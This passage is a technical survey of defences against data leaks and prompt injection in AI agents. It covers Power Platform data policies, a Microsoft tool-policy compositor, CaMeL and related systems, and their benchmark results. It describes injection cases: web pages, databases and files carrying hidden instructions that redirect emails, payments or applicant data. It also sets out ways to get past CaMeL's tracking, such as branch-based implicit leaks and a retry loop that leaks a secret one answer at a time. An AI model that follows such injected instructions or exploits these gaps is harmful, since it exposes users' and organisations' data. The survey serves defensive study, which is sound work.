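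So a company could separate its customer records from Gmail and still let a maker connect the records to an unknown MCP server. An administrator can prevent this by setting the last rule to Blocked and listing the permitted addresses above it. "Ignore" is still useful for a harmless custom tool, such as one that draws charts, because it lets agents in both groups use the tool.

### Exemptions and gaps

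Until early 2025, Copilot Studio enforced data policies only for organisations that opted in. Microsoft then made enforcement the default and stopped allowing exemptions for agents. According to Microsoft's *DLP resource exemption*, administrators could previously exempt up to 2,000 apps, flows or chatbots from each policy. Microsoft scheduled that feature to end in October 2024, although its list of known limitations includes advice on exempting a flow.

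Two separately built flows can each satisfy a policy but violate it together, as when one reads records and calls another that sends email. Microsoft's documentation is contradictory about cloud flows that call desktop flows. Its planning guide states that policies prevent mixing between the two, but its list of limitations states that the platform does not yet compare their groups. Microsoft's page on data policies for agents does not address the similar case of one agent passing its results to another. Administrators who rely on groups should test such hand-offs before trusting them.

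Makers can also move to an environment with looser rules. In the setup instructions for one of its MCP servers, Microsoft tells them to use a developer or sandbox environment instead of the default one, where policies often restrict custom connectors. To limit such workarounds, Microsoft suggests in its planning guide a strict policy that covers every environment except a few named ones and automatically applies to new environments.

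In *The Long and Winding Road of DLP Patches in Power Platform*, the security firm Zenity Labs describes earlier policy bypasses that no longer worked when it retested them. The firm found no clear public explanation from Microsoft of the latest fix.

### An allowlist without groups

Microsoft has designed a successor called advanced connector policies. Administrators list the connectors and actions that makers may use, and the platform blocks everything else, including new connectors. Administrators can even block core connectors such as Outlook, at least in Managed Environments. Microsoft announced the policies' general availability in June 2026 and explained that administrators now need to govern the actions and MCP servers that AI tools use, as well as connectors.

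A copy of Microsoft's notice published by itelio gives 4 June as the feature's general availability date. An undated update at the top says Microsoft has disabled the feature and will announce a new date.

The new policies drop the Business and Non-Business groups. Microsoft's *Advanced connector policies (preview)* says the distinction "wasn't deemed effective in policy management", but gives no data. Part of the reason may be that several policies were difficult to combine. But the groups were the only part of the policy that restricted combinations. With an allowlist, the administrator chooses which connectors makers may use in an environment, and any agent there may combine all of them. The office agent again has five on-off permissions, and the administrator can keep records away from email only by allowing the two in different environments.

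She doesn't have to give up the groups yet, because the platform can apply both systems together and enforce the stricter result. Microsoft also offers a mode that ignores the older data policies, and recommends it to organisations that have fully moved to the new ones. This mode needs particular care with agents, because the new policies do not yet cover HTTP calls or custom connectors. According to Microsoft's description, switching off the older policies would also remove the group rules for plain web requests and for every MCP server that a maker has added through the wizard.

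## Microsoft's compositor: checking a whole set of tools before the session starts

A Power Platform administrator sorts connectors into groups by hand. The Dynamic Security Control Compositor, a design Microsoft researchers described in July 2026, works out the permitted combinations from a short policy for each tool. Before a session starts, the compositor merges the policies of all the tools the agent requests into one, and refuses the session if the tools can't be used together. If the session goes ahead, a second phase monitors which data the agent opens and can end the session early.

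The compositor is a research prototype. Its designers ran the first phase on every pair and triple from a catalogue of 32 tools and walked through three scenarios for the second. They never ran an agent on a task, so they measured which combinations the compositor refuses but not how much work an agent could still finish.

### Six entries per tool

Each tool's policy has six parts:

- The classification is the level of data the tool may handle. In rising order of secrecy, the levels are Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted.
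- The flow is either internal only or outbound.
- A transmission ban, if set, means that data may never leave the organisation.
- The network zones are the parts of the network in which the tool may operate.
- The lifetime is the number of hours a session with the tool may last.
- The controls are security measures from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue. Each is set to a level such as Restrict or the stricter Deny.

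The database tool, for example, is Confidential and internal only, with a lifetime of 24 hours and two controls. The cloud upload tool is Public and outbound, with a lifetime of four hours and four controls. Tools with the same requirements can share a policy, so 16 policies cover all 32 tools.

### Merging the policies

The compositor works in four steps. It collects the policies, resolves their controls, composes their data flow, and checks the controls against the data flow. For tools 1 to *n*, the merged policy follows these formulas:

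| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Control *c* | *L*(*c*) = max *L<sub>i</sub>*(*c*) | the strictest setting wins |
| Classification | *C* = max *C<sub>i</sub>* | the most secret level wins |
| Transmission ban | *B* = *B*<sub>1</sub> or … or *B<sub>n</sub>* | one ban covers the whole session |
| Network zones | *Z* = *Z*<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ *Z<sub>n</sub>* | only zones common to all tools remain |
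| Lifetime | *T* = min *T<sub>i</sub>* | the shortest lifetime wins |

The last step checks whether the session could send secrets out. The compositor refuses the session if any tool is outbound, *C* is above Public, and a control that governs information flow or the organisation's boundary is set to Deny. All four outbound policies in the catalogue include such a control, called Boundary Protection. The compositor therefore refuses a session with both the database and cloud upload, and lists the tools and the control responsible.

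Adding a tool can never loosen the merged policy, because a maximum over more values cannot fall, a minimum cannot rise, an intersection cannot gain members, and joining another value with "or" cannot remove a ban. The designers call this monotonicity. They say that when someone adds a tool to an approved session, a reviewer needs to check it against only the merged policy.

Checking a new tool against each of the others in turn, as a table of pairs does, would miss some conflicts. Suppose one tool may operate in the office network and the cloud, a second in the cloud and the lab, and a third in the lab and the office network. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone admits all three, so *Z* is empty and the compositor refuses the session.

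By the designers' own description, the final check can make a set of tools fail even when every pair in it passes, though they treat the zones as the only source of such failures. Suppose a set contains a Confidential tool, a Public outbound tool and a Public tool that sets Boundary Protection to Deny. If the clearance check described below is off, every pair passes because each lacks one of the three ingredients, but the full set fails. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that when a forbidden result needs several capabilities at once, no graph of pairs can represent the danger, and that three capabilities are enough to produce such a danger.

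Taking the highest classification is called a high-water mark. Clark Weissman introduced the idea in 1969, and the ADEPT system applied it to files. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began a mathematical treatment of secrecy levels that became the standard military model. In that model, a person cleared for Confidential material may read Internal documents but may not write Confidential material into them, so information can move up but not down.

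Bell and LaPadula also proved a "Basic Security Theorem" about their model, which many people took as a reason to prefer it. McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, objected that the same theorem can be proved for obviously insecure models. Monotonicity has a similar weakness. If a careless administrator labelled every tool Public and set no bans, merging would still be monotone, but secrecy levels would never cause a refusal. Monotonicity guarantees that combining tools adds no permission, which is useful, but it can't correct a wrong label.

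### Clearance mode and taint mode

By default the compositor runs in clearance mode, which adds a check that every tool may handle the most secret data in the session:

*C<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *C* for every tool *i*.

Since *C* is the maximum, the rule requires all the tools to be on the same level. It is stricter than Bell and LaPadula's model, because it stops data from moving up as well as down. For example, an agent that edits Confidential files can't look something up in the Internal wiki.

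Taint mode drops this check and keeps the others, so tools of different levels may share a session as long as nothing above Public can reach an outbound tool. The designers intend clearance mode for regulated organisations and taint mode for work that mixes levels.

### What the compositor refused

| Combination | Total | Refused in clearance mode | Refused in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
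| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

These rates describe the catalogue, as the designers acknowledge. In clearance mode, the policies form groups of six Confidential, four Internal, three Public and two Restricted. Tools within a group may mix, which gives 15 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 25 permitted pairs. Email is on its own because it is the only policy that is both Internal and outbound. Read literally, the final check would refuse email even as the only tool in a session.

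Taint mode joins the twelve internal-only policies into one group with 66 permitted pairs. The three Public policies still form a second group, and email is still alone. Both modes therefore split this catalogue into non-overlapping groups, like those in Power Platform. The rates are higher for triples because three policies picked at random are less likely to share a group than two. Every triple made of permitted pairs also passed, so the compositor's ability to catch three-way conflicts made no difference here, and a plain table of pairs would have given the same verdicts.

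The effect on a real agent is easier to judge from the 22 tools that the designers modelled on a production coding agent:

| Mode | Coding tools that may share a session |
|---|---|
| Clearance | nine for files and helper agents; or ten for planning, scheduling and separate working copies; or two for the web; or the shell alone |
| Taint | all except the two web tools; or the two web tools |

The file reader and web search can't share a session in either mode, so a programmer couldn't have the agent look up an error message online while it reads the code that caused the error. Clearance mode also separates the file editor from the shell, so an agent that changes a program can't run the program's tests. Nor can it ask the user a question, because the catalogue puts the question tool among the Internal planning tools.

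The designers recommend leaving the compositor on for every session, whatever the model can do. They argue that this would rarely get in the way because tools on the same level can nearly always be combined. Alternatively, they suggest that an organisation could switch the compositor on, or make it stricter, only after tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. For this coding agent, the default mode would be too restrictive to be practical, but taint mode is plausible if the agent can do without the web.

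### The record kept during the session

A tool's label gives only the most secret data it is supposed to handle. A Confidential file reader may open nothing but public files in one session and a restricted memo in the next. The second phase therefore looks up a label for each file or other resource as the agent opens it. It keeps a taint record with two entries, the highest classification so far (*C<sub>s</sub>*) and whether any resource carried a transmission ban (*B<sub>s</sub>*). When the agent opens resource *r*, the record changes as follows:

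*C<sub>s</sub>* ← max(*C<sub>s</sub>*, *C<sub>r</sub>*) and *B<sub>s</sub>* ← *B<sub>s</sub>* or *B<sub>r</sub>*

Neither entry can go back down before the session ends. Before each call, the system applies three guards:

1. The taint record has a ban, and the requested tool is outbound.
2. The resource that this call would open has a ban, and the session includes an outbound tool.
3. The merged policy from the first phase has a ban, and the requested tool is outbound.

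If any of these conditions holds, the system ends the session and permits no more calls. All three guards depend on a ban. As described, none tests *C<sub>s</sub>*, so Confidential data without a ban would not trigger them.

The designers illustrate this phase with three scenarios. In the first, a research agent reads public documents, queries a product catalogue, runs an analysis script and posts a summary to Slack. Everything it opens is public, so the agent finishes its task. In the second, an agent queries employee salaries, which are Confidential and carry a ban, and then tries to upload to the cloud. The guards end the session. In the third, an agent reads a restricted legal memo and immediately tries to call an outside service, and the guards end that session too.

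None of these sessions could have started. The document reader and the database are Confidential, while Slack, cloud upload and the web service tool are Public and outbound, and the first phase rejects those combinations in both modes. It even rejects the harmless research agent's session, although the second phase would have allowed that agent's work.

The second scenario also doesn't fit the guards. The salary data carries a ban and the session includes an upload tool, so the second guard should have stopped the query. In the designers' account, the query succeeds and only the upload fails. Stopping the query would have kept the salaries out of the model's context.

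With this catalogue, the second phase adds little. The first phase lets an outbound tool share a session only with Public tools, so a guard can fire only when one of those tools reaches banned data, for instance when someone points the upload tool at a restricted file. The taint record would matter more if the first phase were looser, as in Ravindran and Deochake's *ToolGuardian* (2026), which can permit both a tool that reads sensitive local data and a tool that uses the network, then deny an unauthorised network call that follows a sensitive read. The compositor's first phase ignores order because all its formulas are symmetric. It therefore refuses an agent that searches the web before opening a private file, although the search could not have contained anything from the file.

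### The office agent under the compositor

The administrator can encode her five tools much as the catalogue encodes similar ones:

| Tool | Classification | Flow | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | Public | outbound | no |
| `read_customer` | Confidential | internal only | yes |
| `make_chart` | Confidential | internal only | no |
| `post_internal` | Confidential | internal only | no |
| `send_email` | Internal | outbound | no |

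Both outbound tools also have Boundary Protection set to Deny. Records, charts and the company chat may then share a session, while the web and email each need their own. This allows the same six pairs as the best Power Platform grouping and satisfies both her wishes.

The wish to keep web text out of emails is met only because `send_email` happens to be labelled Internal. If she labelled email Public, as the catalogue labels Slack, the compositor would allow `fetch_page` and `send_email` together, and a stranger could dictate an email through a web page. The compositor's levels describe only secrecy. They don't record whether an outsider could have written the text, as the integrity labels in designs such as FIDES and APPA do.

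Taint mode is less restrictive. If she labels `make_chart` Public and keeps it internal only, it holds no secrets and sends nothing out, so by the rules as described it may join any session that is otherwise allowed. Email is still a problem, because it can't share a session even with the chart tool if she labels it Internal, and it can share one with the web if she labels it Public.

She can avoid this by using network zones as group names. She labels email Public and gives records and chat the zone "office", the web "internet", email "mail", and charts all three. All the tools in a session must share a zone, so charts can join the records and chat, or the web, or email, but the web and email can't be in the same session. This allows ten of the twenty pairs, none of them unwanted. In Power Platform she needed two environments to offer the chart tool to both kinds of agent. The drawback is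 that a field meant for network locations now holds information about trust, and a colleague may later mistake the values for errors and change them.

The agent still needs one session for the customer records and another for the lunch email to a supplier. Saving a chart in one session and emailing it in another is also a risk, unless somebody gives the file its own label.

### The shell's label and missing controls

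The catalogue classifies the shell, a tool that runs any command on the computer, as Restricted and internal only. The "internal only" label is accurate only for a shell without network access. An ordinary shell can send a file to any website with one command. In taint mode the shell and the file reader may share a session, so an ordinary shell could leak whatever the agent reads. No guard would fire, because the compositor does not count the shell as outbound.

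Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* gives the same warning about coding agents. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the files and network connections available to shell commands, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it does not cover built-in tools, MCP servers or hooks (scripts that the program runs automatically). Covering them requires running the whole program inside a wider sandbox or a container. Whether the "internal only" label is accurate therefore depends on how someone has set up the machine, which the compositor does not check.

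The merged policy takes the strictest setting among the tools that declare a control, so it leaves out any control that no tool declares. Suppose a developer adds an outbound tool for text messages and forgets to declare the Boundary Protection control. The database tool's two controls are both set to Restrict, so a session with these two tools contains no Deny setting. By the rules as described, the session would pass the final check in taint mode, and the agent could text customer data to anyone.

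Leaving out an entry grants permission, which is the reverse of default deny. Clearance mode would still refuse the session if the text-message tool were Public, because the levels differ. A simple remedy is to reject any outbound policy that lacks Boundary Protection.

### Blocked work against leaked data

The designers defend the compositor's strictness by arguing that people can fix a wrong refusal by amending the policy but can't undo a leak. Saltzer and Schroeder make a similar case for default deny. The argument is sound for a single decision, but it doesn't establish how many wrong refusals are acceptable to prevent one leak.

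Tests of related designs give some idea of how much harmless work such checks might block. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with a crude lock that marks a whole session as tainted or clean. The lock refused 10 of 12 harmless coding workflows. The sample is tiny, and several of the researchers work for a company, so the comparison deserves caution.

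*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of test that the compositor lacks. Its system gives each piece of data a budget, the set of sinks the data may still reach. When a tool combines several inputs, the output may reach only the sinks in every input's budget. The model's context also has a budget, which shrinks as data enters the context. This works much like a session's taint record.

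On 82 tasks with five models, this reduced successful attacks from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, depending on the model, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. On a harder set of harmless tasks, it wrongly blocked 45%. Resetting the context's budget between tasks reduced that to 20%, which is still high but supports the compositor designers' advice to split work into smaller sets of tools.

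When people repair a wrong refusal, they may also create a leak. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined how administrators fix refusals of legitimate access. They often granted too much access, in many cases after trial and error, and 38.1% of cases ended with a new security misconfiguration. According to the study, this was largely because error messages gave administrators too little information.

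The compositor does better on that point, since it identifies the policy entry that caused each refusal. But the quickest fix can still be far too broad. Suppose a programmer complains that the agent can't read files and search the web together, and someone relabels the file reader's policy as Public. Four tools share that policy, and in taint mode each could now be combined with any of the five Public outbound tools. The edit would allow 20 new pairs of tools, including the file reader with cloud upload. After that, only a ban on an individual file could stop the agent from sending it out.

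### Who writes the labels

The designers divide the work between tool developers and a central security team. Developers write the policy for their own tool, because they know best what data it touches and where it sends that data. But they also have a reason to choose the most permissive policy that makes the tool run smoothly, so the security team owns the classification scheme and the list of controls, sets minimum classifications, and audits the results. When the compositor refuses a session, the blocked developer usually has the strongest reason to get the rule changed, but only the owner of the blocking policy can relax it. The work is ongoing, because each new version of a tool may need a new policy.

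Small error rates add up under this arrangement. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, points out that one mislabelled source is enough to leave a catalogue open. If people make *M* independent labelling decisions and get each one wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one hole is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>.

With an error rate of 8% and 60 secret sources, the chance of a hole is 99.3%, even though the labels would stop 92% of individual attacks. If a single decision covered all 60 sources, the chance of a hole would fall to 8%, but a mistake would expose all of them.

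Karunanithi also had fifteen language models write policies for 114 real tools from four MCP servers. He tested the policies in ChainCaps and a second system, not in the compositor, but the same arithmetic applies to any system in which combining tools can't correct a wrong label. Policies written from the tools' descriptions alone blocked 89% of attacks on average, yet nine of the fifteen models' catalogues left at least one route to the outside open.

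When the models also received the organisation's rules, six catalogues were still open. Two small models made 155 of the 175 errors in that round. Three leading models together made one error in 279 decisions, and that error left one of their catalogues open. In Jiang and colleagues' own comparison, expert policies blocked every attack, while naive policies blocked only 27.3% of them.

Errors by one author tend to cluster, which reduces the number of independent decisions. Under the compositor's division of labour, a different developer handles each tool, which raises *M*. The central team's minimum classifications lower it again, because a rule such as "anything reading customer data must be at least Confidential" is one decision that covers many tools. The security team can also check that rule far more thoroughly than it could check each developer's label.

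## CaMeL: an interpreter that tracks where each argument came from

Order rules, connector groups and the compositor all block the lunch email to a supplier once the office agent has read a customer's record, because the record is in the model's context. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025, keeps the record away from the model that decides what to do. A separate program stores the record and tracks which later values depend on it. The administrator can write rules about individual arguments, such as the recipient of an email.

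### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the agent's work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL uses them:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program contains every tool call the task may need.
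2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the calls. It stores the results in variables, and the privileged model never receives their contents.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources, meaning where it came from, and its readers, meaning who may see it. It also records which values went into which others.
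5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in a web page cannot add a tool call, because the program is already complete when the page is read, but it can still change the data. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) retells the CaMeL paper's example, in which a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a document. Someone who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the planned call then sends the document there. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply, and the program sends that reply.

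The tags are meant to catch both cases. The false address is tagged with the notes as its source, and the quarantined model's answer counts as private if any of its inputs is private.

### The email rule as a function

A CaMeL policy is a Python function that receives the requested call, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allowed" or "denied" with a reason. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce one policy that denies a password change unless the new password comes from a trusted source.

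The administrator's email rule could look like this. It is a sketch in the same style, in which `origins` returns every source that a value depends on:

```
MAY_COME_FROM = {
    "recipient":  {"user", "read_customer.email"},
    "body":       {"user"},
    "attachment": {"user", "make_chart"},
}

def check_send_email(arguments):
    for name, value in arguments.items():
        for origin in origins(value):
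            if origin not in MAY_COME_FROM.get(name, set()):
                return Denied(name + " depends on " + origin)
    return Allowed()
```

Each argument has its own list of allowed origins. The recipient may come from the user or from the address field of a customer record, but the body may come only from the user. The function denies any other origin, so it is default deny for this one tool. She would need a similar function for `fetch_page`, or a phone number could still be sent out in a web address.

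Suppose an employee asks the agent to tell a customer, Rossi, that the office is closed on Friday. The privileged model writes:

```
customer = read_customer("Rossi")
send_email(recipient=customer.email,
           body="Our office is closed on Friday.")
```

Another employee asks the agent to send the same message to the contact address on Rossi's website:

```
page = fetch_page(site)      # the employee typed the address
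contact = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contact address", page)
send_email(recipient=contact,
           body="Our office is closed on Friday.")
```

| Run | Origins of the recipient | Origins of the body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address from the record | `user`, `read_customer.email` | `user` | allowed |
| Address from the website | `user`, `fetch_page` | `user` | denied: "recipient depends on fetch_page" |

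The body is treated as coming from the user because the privileged model wrote it from the request alone. In the second run, a hidden instruction on the page might have substituted an attacker's address, and the policy would have stopped the email. The policy also stops the email if the page is legitimate, because it checks where the address came from, not whether it is correct.

The same function allows the lunch email after the agent has read a record. Like labels on data, it distinguishes a harmless chart from a chart of customer payments, because the interpreter records the payments as a source of the chart.

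### Test results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on the suite introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024), which originally had 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. The tasks take place in simulations of office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the suite puts the attacker's text where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated world, for instance whether money has moved. Each attacked run gives two results, one for the user's task and one for the attack.

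CaMeL's designers wrote in the first version of their paper that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a claim Willison quoted in April 2025. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), citing the 2026 conference version, reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's evaluation. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment as a document instructed, and the attacker had changed the document. The designers consider this outside the threats CaMeL addresses. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, but the suite's text matching counted this as a successful injection.

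Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in the 2025 paper. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two later models, running each task three times. The attack figures cover only the runs that finished.

| Model | Policies | Harmless tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
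| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Turning the policies on stopped the few remaining attacks but also stopped nearly half of the harmless work. Attack rates were low without policies partly because, in about two thirds of the test's pairs of task and attack, the attack needs tool calls that a program written for the user's task would never contain.

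Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on all 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It solved 49, and the policies blocked at least 17 others. In banking it solved 6 of 16, or 37.5%, the same share that GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 achieved. The match across three models suggests that the policies set the limit here. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a lower result for CaMeL, 29 of 97 tasks, with no success in 629 attacks. The paper's own system solved 59 tasks and let four attacks through. The 29 may understate what CaMeL can do, because *SecureClaw* adapted CaMeL's code for this comparison.

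In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and tested five models on 949 pairs of task and attack. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL without policies. Almost all the successful attacks on undefended agents were against two older models, GPT-4.1, where 36.1% of attacks succeeded, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 24.6% did. The rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5.

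On this evidence, a company using GPT-5.5 gains nothing measurable from CaMeL. But AgentDojo's attacks do not adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

### Planning before reading

Even without policies, CaMeL reduced the success rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for several agents, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. Most of the failures occurred because the program was complete before the agent had read anything. A CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program, while an ordinary agent can call another tool if it discovers halfway through that it needs one.

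The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a description of it to every tool. In some runs, when one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it returned data for similar ones, and the calling agent's program continued without detecting the substitution.

Some requests don't fit the design. If an employee tells the agent to do whatever a customer asks in her latest email, the steps depend on an email that the privileged model can't read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which two of CaMeL's designers co-wrote, acknowledges that the two-model pattern has no solution for such tasks.

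The privileged model can find a workaround, but the workaround removes the protection. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the runs by Garby and colleagues, the privileged model wrote a loop that translated each instruction in the file into a tool call. Whoever controlled the file could then choose the calls, and two such attacks succeeded with policies turned off.

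Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include the CaMeL designer Ilia Shumailov, reply that stronger models are better at planning in advance. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, lost 13.4 points on AssetOpsBench. That is a clear improvement, but better planning can't help when the steps are in the untrusted text. FIDES and APPA instead label the agent's whole context as it grows.

### Who writes the policies, and who approves exceptions

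The designers wrote 28 policies for tools that change something in AgentDojo's four settings, and rules for tagging the output of 46 other tools. They acknowledge that people have to write such policies and keep them up to date. Willison is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires end users to think about security policies, since he has trouble with them himself after two decades in the field. An administrator can write the policies once for the whole company so that employees don't have to, but she still has to predict what the employees will need.

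When a policy denies a call, the agent can ask the user to approve it. The designers accept that users tire of these requests and approve everything. The low refusal rate among Anthropic's paid testers suggests these approvals would provide little protection.

To replace the prompts, Garby and colleagues let the model in their agent, Randori, mark certain untrusted data as acceptable when it writes the program, before any outside text can influence it. With GPT-5.2, Randori solved 36 of 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task where the user told the agent to pay whatever a file specified.

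The comparison somewhat favors Randori, because Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. The model also grants its own exceptions, and an overly broad one would undo the administrator's rule. When the model could not make exceptions, Randori solved 30 tasks instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus, and 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5.

Some of the lost tasks may be ones that a careful administrator would want to refuse. In TypeGuard, a related system, turning policies on cut success on the Slack tasks from 15 of 21 to 8. The TypeGuard paper observes that many of these tasks require flows "that no secure policy would admit". Paying a bill from an unverified file is a similar case in banking.

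### Leaks through the program's branches

A program could email a supplier only if a customer is in debt, and the email's arrival would then reveal the debt. CaMeL blocks the obvious version, in which the call to `send_email` comes directly under a test of the balance, because the interpreter counts the test as a source of everything that happens inside the branch. Garby and colleagues show that two extra variables defeat this. Adapted to the office agent, their example is:

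```
settled = True
owes = True
if customer.balance > 0:
    settled = False
if settled:
    owes = False
if owes:
    send_email(recipient=supplier, body="Regards")
```

| | Customer owes money | Customer owes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| `settled` | False, tagged `read_customer` | True, untagged |
| `owes` | True, untagged | False, untagged |
| Email | sent | not sent |

If the customer owes money, the program skips the line `owes = False`. The interpreter tags only the assignments it runs, so `owes` stays untagged even though its value depends on the balance. The leak depends on what would have happened in a different run, which is the difficulty Schneider described for monitors. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* similarly concludes that tags do not protect every program if they follow data but not control flow.

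An attacker can't insert these lines through a web page, because the privileged model writes the program before the page is read. The gap matters more if that model writes similar lines by accident, or if the administrator wants a guarantee that covers every program.

Garby and colleagues found a second leak in how CaMeL handles errors. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the privileged model for a new one, and this loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks the data. Whether a policy stopped the program may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about it. Thirty-four answers are enough to identify a ten-digit phone number, which the model could then write into its next program as trusted text. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this leak, but offers no formal guarantee.

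The researchers also found a simpler bug, in which text from an untrusted source is treated as trusted once the program inserts it into a longer string. This could be the more serious problem for the office agent, because programs routinely assemble emails that way.

CaMeL's designers had called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept the criticism about branches, which also applies to their extension of CaMeL, and say the interpreter needs to be stronger. Their version doesn't retry failed programs, so it avoids the second leak.

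### Handing work to another agent

The extension covers several CaMeL agents working together. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The coordinating agent's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added an email to its program. The applicants' details went to the attacker even though all three agents had followed CaMeL's rules, with no data policies set.

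In the repaired version, an agent sends an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and a set of variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The variables keep their tags, so a policy such as the administrator's email rule could still apply after the hand-over. With this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models. Performance on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

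### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL's privileged model writes a complete program before the first tool call, which lets CaMeLoT, a system built by Nikolaou and colleagues, check the program against rules about entire runs. For example, a rule could require someone to approve disconnecting a computer before the agent does it. If some path through the program would break a rule, CaMeLoT sends the privileged model a description of that path and prompts it for a corrected program.

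In a test with seven deliberately unsafe programs, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL's policies can't easily express, so the result shows that the check works but not how often anyone would need it. CaMeLoT also reproduces 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies without running anything. It can't determine things like who has access to a file when it is shared, so CaMeL still has to check these during the run. CaMeLoT doesn't separate private data from public data, so the interpreter would still have to enforce the office's rule about customer records.

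### Programmatic tool calling in current products

Some commercial agents also write programs that call tools, mainly to save time and money. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documents a feature that lets Claude write Python code that runs in an isolated container and can pass one tool's result straight to another. Only the code's final output enters Claude's context. In an internal test with 75 tools, the feature reduced billed input tokens by about 38%.

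A developer can set a field called `allowed_callers` for each tool:

| Value | Who may call the tool |
|---|---|
| `direct` (the default) | Claude, through an ordinary tool call |
| `code_execution_20260120` | code that Claude has written |
| both | either |

The field specifies what may call a tool but places no condition on the data in the call, so no combination of values can express the administrator's rule. If she lets code call both `read_customer` and `send_email`, the code can put a record into an email. If she reserves `send_email` for direct calls, the code can print the record into Claude's context, and Claude can then write the email itself. For a tool with a single permitted caller, Anthropic also says Claude "is guided to" follow the setting, which is weaker than a promise to refuse other calls.

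The developer's client can still refuse calls to the developer's own tools. Each time the code makes one, the container pauses and the client receives the call and its arguments, but no record of where the arguments came from. The client also receives the code, so a developer could try to trace the data through it, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

Tracing alone would give less protection with Claude than it does in CaMeL. CaMeL's privileged model reads only the user's request, so the text it writes directly into the program is trustworthy. Claude may have read a web page earlier in the conversation, so an email address it types into its code could come from an attacker.

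## FIDES and APPA: labels that decide each call, and ways to recover from a block

CaMeL can trust the program it runs because the model that wrote it has read only the user's request. FIDES, a design Microsoft researchers published in May 2025, lets the main model read tool results as it works. The client labels the model's whole context as well as each piece of data.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have influenced it. The client combines labels whenever data is combined, and checks them before each tool call.

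### How labels combine

In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. Combined data takes the stricter value for each property, so a summary of a trusted secret memo and an untrusted public web page is untrusted and secret. The four possible labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join (written ⊔), the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Trusted public data is at the bottom, untrusted secret data is at the top, and data may move up but not down.

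A list of permitted readers can replace the choice between public and secret. Writing *i* for integrity and *R* for the set of readers, labels combine as follows:

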